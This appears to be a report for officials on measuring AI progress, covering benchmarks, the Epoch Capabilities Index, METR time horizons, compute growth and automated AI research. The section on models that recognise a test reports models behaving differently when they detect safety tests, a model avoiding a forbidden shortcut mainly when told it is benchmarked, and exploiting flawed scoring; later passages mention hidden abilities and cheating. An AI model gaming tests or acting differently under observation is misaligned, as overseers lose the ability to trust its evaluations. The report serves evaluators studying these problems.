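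Quite rare mistakes can cause a drop of that size. If a model has an independent 3% chance of error on each try, it will get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time, and twenty only 54%. Real errors are not independent, because some questions are hard for a model every time. If the same 3% of questions caused every error, the model would get the other 97% right on all five tries. The tester can't tell from a single-try score which pattern a model follows, and so has to repeat the questions.

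An official could write: "On 500 questions chosen because they are easy for people and have misled AI, the best model was right 97% of the time on one try. It answered 86% of the questions correctly on all five tries." Quoting only the 97% would exaggerate the model's ability to a reader who cares about unsupervised work, while quoting only the 86% could unfairly dismiss it, because the tester deliberately chose questions that AI tends to fail.

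### Models that recognise a test

Testers want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. On 3 December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarised a warning from OpenAI that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. The same summary reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has told policymakers that methods for monitoring models are developing too slowly compared with the models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models in a few months.

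*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared how agents responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety tests and in similar real use. All six models made the right choice less often in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the other direction. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use were those that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

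At least one newer model does seem to react to the mere mention of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut planted in it. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls tentative, took a few days, and the added line was the one that had looked most revealing in earlier experiments, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

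These experiments concern conduct and provide little direct evidence about scores in mathematics or science, where any model can detect that it is taking an exam. Capability scores can still be too high if a model exploits a flaw in the scoring program, as Fable 5.2 did on a programming task with a known flaw, or too low if a model hides an ability. Testers can look for both problems by reading the records of each run, repeating some tasks with and without a line that mentions the test, and asking the developer how often the model succeeds at similar work for real customers.

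### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Since most benchmarks saturate within a year or two, no single one can show a long trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index to join some 40 of them on one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C*, and gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

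1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A computer searches for the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. The models need not all have been run on the same tests. If an old model was run on tests A and B, and a new model on B and C, their results on B allow the two to be compared. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025.

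For a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 140 on the index would score 50%. Models at 150, 160 and 170 would score 73%, 88% and 95%. Each of these 10-point gains on the index adds less to the score than the one before. The index corrects for this, so saturation alone should not make AI progress appear to slow.

Epoch reported that the top score on the index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Its analysts fitted two straight lines to the record scores over time, with the bend at the date that fitted best. Later that year, developers began to release reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, so a real acceleration is plausible. But few models set records before 2024, which makes the earlier speed uncertain. Reasoning models also improved most in mathematics and programming, so an index with many tests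 in those subjects will show a larger speed-up than one with few. Analysts could remove those tests and check whether the bend remains. Time horizons, which measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, offer a partly separate check.

The UN panel wrote in July that "empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities". An official who repeats this should name the measurement, because the claim is much easier to defend for an index of benchmarks than for AI's performance at work in general.

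A combined index also hides uneven abilities. Stanford HAI notes that one Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Two models could have the same index score even if only one can read a clock. This matters for general AI because under several definitions, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

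The index also hides differences in setup. On the made-up benchmark above, Astra's index score would be 145 based on its 62.7% with the standard setup, and 209 based on its 99.9% with the adapter. That gap is three times the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, though including other benchmarks would shrink it. If a model scored 100% on every test, the formula would set no upper limit on its capability, so an index still needs new, hard benchmarks. Officials can use the index to describe the speed of progress, provided they print the separate scores beside it.

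### What to print beside a score

A reader needs the facts below to check a score or compare it with another. If the tester has not supplied one of these facts, the report should say so rather than leave the line out. The entries on the right describe GPT-6 Astra's standard result on ARC-AGI-3.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, version and question set | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games |
| What full marks mean | Every level solved in no more actions than the median person who solved it |
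| Model, reasoning setting and date | GPT-6 Astra, maximum, September 2026 |
| Who ran the test | ARC Prize |
| Setup | Standard: the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward |
| Score and margin of error | 62.7%, with no margin given |
| Result with the developer's own setup | 98.6% at the same reasoning setting |
| Tries, and which one counted | Best of six reasoning settings |
| Cost | $26,098 |
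| Human comparison | About 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles |
| Protection against contamination | Games not published, but sent to the developer's servers during the test |
| Checks for cheating and test recognition | ARC Prize studied records of play, but reported no check for test recognition |

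## Measuring how much work AI can do alone

Many benchmark questions take a person minutes, but most jobs include projects that take days or months. An official judging how close AI is to matching people therefore needs to know how large a task an AI agent can finish without help. METR, the research group that tests AI agents, measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person.

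The hours measure how hard the task is for a person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might need only twenty minutes for a two-hour task.

### From a stopwatch to a horizon

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts by paying contractors with about five years' experience to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. When METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate, usually from a researcher or an expert.

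Next, METR adjusts the software around the model on a small separate set of tasks, to avoid underestimating what the model can do. The resulting agent then attempts each task several times, and METR counts each attempt as a pass or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), sets the pass mark at a human level. For the eight-hour research tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

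METR then fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, to the results. For a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve gives a success rate of

1/(1 + e<sup>−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)</sup>)

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families, and that METR gives tasks in larger families less weight.

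A model may succeed consistently on some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart would know which two-hour jobs to give GPT-5 and which to withhold.

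### The gap between 50% and 80%

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed 80% of the time. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds are 1 at a success rate of 50% and 4 at 80%. Suppose the slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, so halving the length multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.8. Raising the odds from 1 to 4 then takes ln 4/0.6, or about 2.3 halvings. For a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the 80% horizon is 12/2<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 2.4 hours. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be under four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more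 tasks, most of them very short.

The gap was even wider for a real model. In early 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of just over one hour. That implies a slope of about 0.4 per doubling of task length.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a model's occasional failures on those tasks flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested this effect by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Across several reasonable curves, METR found that recent models' 50% horizons could be up to 35% lower and their 80% horizons up to 100% higher. An official reporting what AI can do reliably should quote the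 80% figure and describe it as rough.

### Whether the tasks are still long enough

The tasks in METR's main set, Time Horizon 1.1, are too short for the newest models. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours, and few come close. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the set, which is larger than its predecessor, in January, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

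*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. The top of that range is more than twice as long as the longest task, so the estimate there depends only on the shape of the curve.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a set with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

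| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week, on the new tasks |

The new tasks are long enough to measure Astra, but METR's data on human times is weaker because most of those times are now estimates. Under the older method, METR found that 80% of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the true time. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore easily take 10 hours or 160, though errors partly cancel out over many tasks.

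METR also added tasks that need judgement, which a computer can't easily score. It asked models to design new AI tests for its staff to use, but the staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to support a trend.

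A model's absence from METR's chart means little, because METR has limited staff and skips some releases. In August 2026, METR's page still listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### The British government's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute has its own series of measurements, which gives officials a partly independent check. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers tests of more than 30 models. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40%.

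The institute also applied METR's method to its cyber security tasks. The 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. The institute calls eight months an estimated upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter. The times it uses for how long people take are experts' estimates rather than measurements.

These rates are slower than METR's recent ones, but the two series don't conflict, because they cover different tasks and the British one ends before the fast gains of 2026. The institute also says its tests may generally underestimate the best that models can do. It has since turned to harder tests. In one in December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network.

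The institute called it "plausible" that the trend may lead to general AI "in the coming years". That statement has no date, probability or definition, so the measurements reported with it are far more useful to another government. The institute also warned readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

### What happens when the trend is extended

People often extend METR's trend to predict when AI will be able to do a month's work. The number of doublings from a horizon *a* to a horizon *b* is log<sub>2</sub>(*b*/*a*), and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait.

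A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings (log<sub>2</sub>(167/12)) from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. If the figure doubles every 4.6 months, it would reach a working month in about 17 months, in July 2027. If it doubles every 6.6 months, it would take about 25 months, until March 2028. Both doubling times are within the range of four to seven months that the UN panel cited.

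The starting point affects the wait even more than the rate does. This table gives the wait in months from February 2026, starting from Opus 4.6's estimated horizon and from each end of its 95% interval. Faisal gives the 3.6-month rate for METR's November update.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.6 months | Every 6.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 18 | 23 | 33 |
| 12 hours | 14 | 17 | 25 |
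| 66 hours | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The same published result can therefore support an estimated wait of five months or of almost three years. An official who reports only "July 2027" leaves out nearly all of that uncertainty.

Events since February favour the faster rates. OpenAI released Astra in September, seven months after the 12-hour result. By then, the horizon would have reached about 34 hours with a 4.6-month doubling time, or about 25 hours with a 6.6-month one. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra exceeded both, and the implied doubling time is about four months. The comparison is rough because METR measured the two models on different tasks. But four months is close to METR's earlier estimate for models since 2023, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives as 129 days (a little over four months), with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

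Forecasters who knew the data well were too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 made her forecast look conservative, and by September Astra had reached roughly the top of her range.

That record is a reason to take the trend seriously, but not to assume that it will continue. METR rejects a logistic curve, in which growth would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. It also notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so past data can't show where growth would level off. The doublings may also not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily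 with the logarithm of the time people need. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A trend line that includes the easier range may make later progress look more certain than it is.

An official report should state a projection's condition and limits in the same paragraph as the projection. For example, a projection that starts from 40 hours in September 2026 could read: "If the length of software tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts keeps doubling every 3.6 to 6.6 months, it will reach a working month between about April and November 2027. This projection does not apply to work that needs judgement or high reliability. We will withdraw it if no model has reached 80 hours by the end of April 2027."

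Even then, a model with a month-long horizon could not reliably do a month of work. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed as wide as it was for Opus 4.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about 15 hours, or two working days.

### How much the objections matter

Critics most often object that METR's tasks are too tidy, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, a training method, also works best on such tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model passed 30% on the messier half of METR's original tasks. METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it. It replies that horizons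 in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different levels. That supports a claim that AI is improving quickly in many fields, but it does not justify applying the software horizon to, say, legal work.

The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem for anyone who quotes a single model's horizon. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of research tasks that the model excelled at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Cheating has a similar effect. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate.

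The human times are also open to doubt. METR's contractors have never seen the project before, so they take longer than an employee who knows it. If a repair takes a newcomer eight hours and the regular engineer two, an agent that completes it has passed an eight-hour task but saved the employer two hours of work. METR therefore advises readers to treat the times as those of a new hire or a freelancer. Random errors in the times probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, and one METR estimate suggests that correcting this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%. But METR also ignores people's failed attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

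These errors affect the measured speed of progress much less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The exception is an error that grows with the length of the task, for example because METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. The November results are open to this kind of error, since METR relies heavily on estimates for its longest tasks. For now, an official can be more confident that horizons have doubled every few months than that a particular model's horizon is 40 hours.

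### Tests of real paid work

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by using projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 of them, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. People compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the AI's work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's.

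The highest share of freelance projects completed by an AI agent rose from 2.5% (about 6 of 240) to 16% (about 38) in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The 95% range around the 16% is roughly 11% to 21%, well above 2.5%, so the rise is too large to be luck. The 16% dates from about the middle of 2026, before OpenAI released Astra, so an official should treat it as a minimum.

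The median project took about 11.5 hours of professional work, according to Scale AI, which is close to the length at which Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on METR's tasks. Agents did much worse on freelance work of similar length, probably because it includes skills such as 3D design and because a paying client's standard is harder to meet than an automatic check.

The automation rate is also a poor guide to the monetary value of the work automated. The median project was worth $200, but the mean was $600, so a few expensive projects account for much of the total. If agents mostly succeed at the cheap projects, they have automated well under 16% of the work by value.

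OpenAI's GDPval covers a broader range of office work. Professionals compare a model's finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with one made by an experienced person. A score of 70% would mean that they rated the model's product as good or better in 70% of comparisons. It would not mean that the model could do 70% of the job, because someone else had already decided what the product should be and gathered the files. Brand and Burnham make this point about both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that a profession could be fully automated.

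Companies' records of their own AI use reflect ordinary work more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used such data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons. Faisal gives these estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculated that projections from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

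Those ratios probably overstate METR's error. Naam compared the company data with estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not with horizons that METR had measured. Employees may also have given the models some impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. A rough check without the index still leaves a large gap. If Astra's 80% horizon is as far below its 50% horizon as Opus 4.6's was, it is about 3.6 hours, or 14 times OpenAI's figure.

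Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. One research organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but other employers could copy the test. A government department could give the best models 50 assignments that its staff have already completed, have managers grade both sets of work without knowing which is which, and repeat the exercise every six months.

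## Using figures on compute, spending and automated AI research

Testing AI on real work takes months and needs the help of employers. Counting chips is easier, so officials often measure the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, money and researchers' time. Governments already hold some of the data. Securities regulators receive the accounts of listed companies, grid operators know which data centres have asked for power, and export-control offices record licences for advanced chips. Inputs also give early notice, because a company has to build a data centre before training a model there, and the largest data centres take about two years to build.

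### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated on 5 November 2026. The range for training compute comes from Epoch AI's summary of its research, and the estimated length of training runs comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis.

| Input | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× |
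| Length of their training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× | 1.3× to 1.5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | Not given |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Not given |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | Not given |

The rates are roughly consistent with one another. If developers spend 3.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times the performance, training compute should grow about 5.2-fold. Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending rather than better chips.

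The figure for chips covers new sales, so an official estimating the total stock has to add up past sales and subtract retired chips. Sales growth has slowed since 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold.

Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, without an error range. Company accounts are a good source for such totals because auditors check them, but they rarely separate AI from everything else. Amazon's capital spending, for example, includes warehouses. A careless analyst can also count a data centre twice if one company builds it and another leases it. An official can give a range for AI spending by publishing one total that includes only what the companies attribute to AI and another that includes all their data centres.

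High spending also reflects what investors expect. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's strategy chief, called the industry's trillion-dollar spending a bet on AI that makes better AI, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. He admitted that today's revenue cannot justify it. An official who cites this spending as evidence that general AI is near is relying on the opinion of the people spending the money.

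### Multiplying compute by efficiency

Researchers also use better designs, data and training methods to get the same performance from less compute. If a new method needs a third of the operations, its compute multiplier is 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes effective compute as training compute times these multipliers.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and is 3,375 (15<sup>3</sup>) times as large after three years. The low and high cases here use Epoch AI's range for training compute and assumed rates for efficiency.

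| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, per year | 4× | 5× | 6× |
| Efficiency, per year (assumed) | 2× | 3× | 4× |
| Effective compute after three years | 512× | 3,375× | 13,824× |

The high case is 27 times the low one. This range is somewhat too wide, because both rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but a report that gave only the central figure would look far more precise than the evidence allows.

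An inspector with access to a data centre could count the operations in a training run, but researchers have to infer a multiplier by comparing the performance of models trained with old and new methods. The result depends on which test they use, because a method that saves two-thirds of the computing on one task may save much less on another. Effective compute therefore includes a judgement about performance, so an official shouldn't present it as independent evidence that performance has improved.

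### Why more compute does not guarantee more ability

The usual argument from compute to ability rests on scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. Teams at OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 trained many language models of different sizes. They found that the models' error in predicting the next piece of text fell smoothly as training compute rose. A simple version of the curve is

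*L* = *E* + *kC*<sup>−α</sup>

Here *L* is the prediction error, *C* is the training compute, and *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes. Researchers choose *E*, *k* and α to fit their data. If α is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 21%, and 125 times the compute cuts it by about 38%.

This is a regularity in past data, and no known principle requires it to hold for runs larger than those researchers have measured. It also depends on developers having enough good data to go with the extra computing. Even if the curve holds, it predicts error on text, and no accepted formula converts a 38% cut in that error into the ability to do a company's accounts.

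Progress in AI capability does not always track growth in training compute, which has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up on two other measures and thinks reasoning models drove it. An official who projected the index from compute in mid-2024 could have forecast compute correctly and still badly underestimated later progress.

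### Computing during use, and cheap models

Reasoning models get better answers partly by using more compute each time they are used, and figures on training compute don't include this. A language model needs about two operations per active parameter (a weight it uses at that step) to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. With 100 billion active parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. If the model first reasons for a million tokens, the answer takes about a thousand times as many operations, though the training compute is the same.

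The companies can afford far more of this than their customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford put the difference at "like 10,000x", as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This was a loose remark, not a measurement, but even a hundredfold difference would mean that a developer's staff see abilities that the public does not.

Reported costs for cheap models are easy to misread. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. This covered rented chip time for that run but not the earlier experiments. Some people exaggerated by treating it as the full price of catching up with American companies, while others dismissed it as a trick and missed a real gain in efficiency. DeepSeek trained the model, which had 37 billion active parameters,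 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run used roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, much less than the largest runs of the time.

### What could slow the growth

Leading developers cannot increase training compute fivefold a year forever if the world's chip sales grow only 2.5-fold a year. They have done so until now partly by taking a larger share of the chips and partly by training for longer. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year (5 divided by 1.4, the yearly growth in run length). Training compute would then rise 46-fold in three years instead of 125-fold.

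Developers could respond by using more chips, if they can get the chips and the electricity. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes them, the capacity of the largest site will grow only about 2.2-fold a year, and developers who want to keep up the old rate of growth will have to train across several sites.

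Money may also run short. At 3.5-fold growth a year, developers who spend $1 billion on a training run today would spend $43 billion on one in three years. Epoch AI notes that top developers could soon use so much of the world's computing power that their growth would depend on its total production. Spending is already so high that speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes.

The supply of good human writing is finite too. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote and on problems whose answers a computer can check. This works well for mathematics and programming, but it is less clear how far it will help with work that needs judgement.

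None of this means a slowdown has begun. On its November page, Epoch AI still describes the growth in compute, cost and power as set to continue through 2030. An official could reasonably report fivefold growth as the current rate, name the limits above, and project a range of 46-fold to 125-fold growth over three years.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which developers must report to the government. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's disclosure law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Ten thousand chips running for a hundred days might perform 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which exceeds the EU threshold but not California's.

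Such a threshold works fairly well as a trigger for reporting. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and small companies and university laboratories can be sure the rule doesn't cover them. A test of ability would come later and be easier to dispute.

The same threshold is a poor measure of ability and gets worse with time. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold about every 17 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models no longer near the frontier. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, below both thresholds. By the estimate above, DeepSeek's V3 was below both from the start.

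Counts of models above a threshold also need care. Epoch AI counts only notable, publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. It warns that for a threshold far below the frontier, such as 10<sup>23</sup>, the true number could easily be four times its projections. Its research summary lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so developers have very probably done larger runs since without publishing the figures.

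An official can defensibly report how many known models were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but would need test results for those models to describe them as "approaching general AI".

### When AI does the research

All these projections assume that people will keep improving AI methods at about the same rate. Automated AI research, which means using AI systems to improve AI systems, could change that rate. Better models would help researchers find efficient methods sooner, and those methods would produce better models. A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken this loop, and so could diminishing returns, because the easiest improvements come first.

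The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with about two and a half full-time equivalents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

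METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. On the main public measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

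When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue from released models alone that the rate has not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. A government that tracks only public releases might therefore have seen no acceleration.

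METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would be adding 0.8 years of progress, at the old rate, each year. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI would be adding only 0.24 years, and if it is three times as fast, 1.6 years. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

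### What outsiders can check

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

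The cause of the speed-up is less certain than its size. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. Researchers need computing to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

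(labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

To triple the rate through labour alone, AI would have to multiply researchers' effective labour by about 7.4. If research compute rises in proportion, tripling both labour and compute is enough. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half. The objection is plausible, but Tadepalli inferred the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic's actual figures would help settle the matter. Even then, people could disagree about whether to credit AI with the gains from compute that was worth buying only because AI had made researchers faster.

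Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, reads the same result as evidence of a huge effect on researchers. If training compute grows at its old rate, better methods must supply all the extra progress. Let *s* be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. For the total rate of progress to double, the rate of progress from better methods must rise by a factor of 1 + 1/*s*, which is 3 if *s* is one-half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and research compute matter equally, and research compute does not grow faster, labour must rise by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 times to allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

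That is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally, but this agreement is weak evidence. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since, but self-reports have not necessarily become more accurate.

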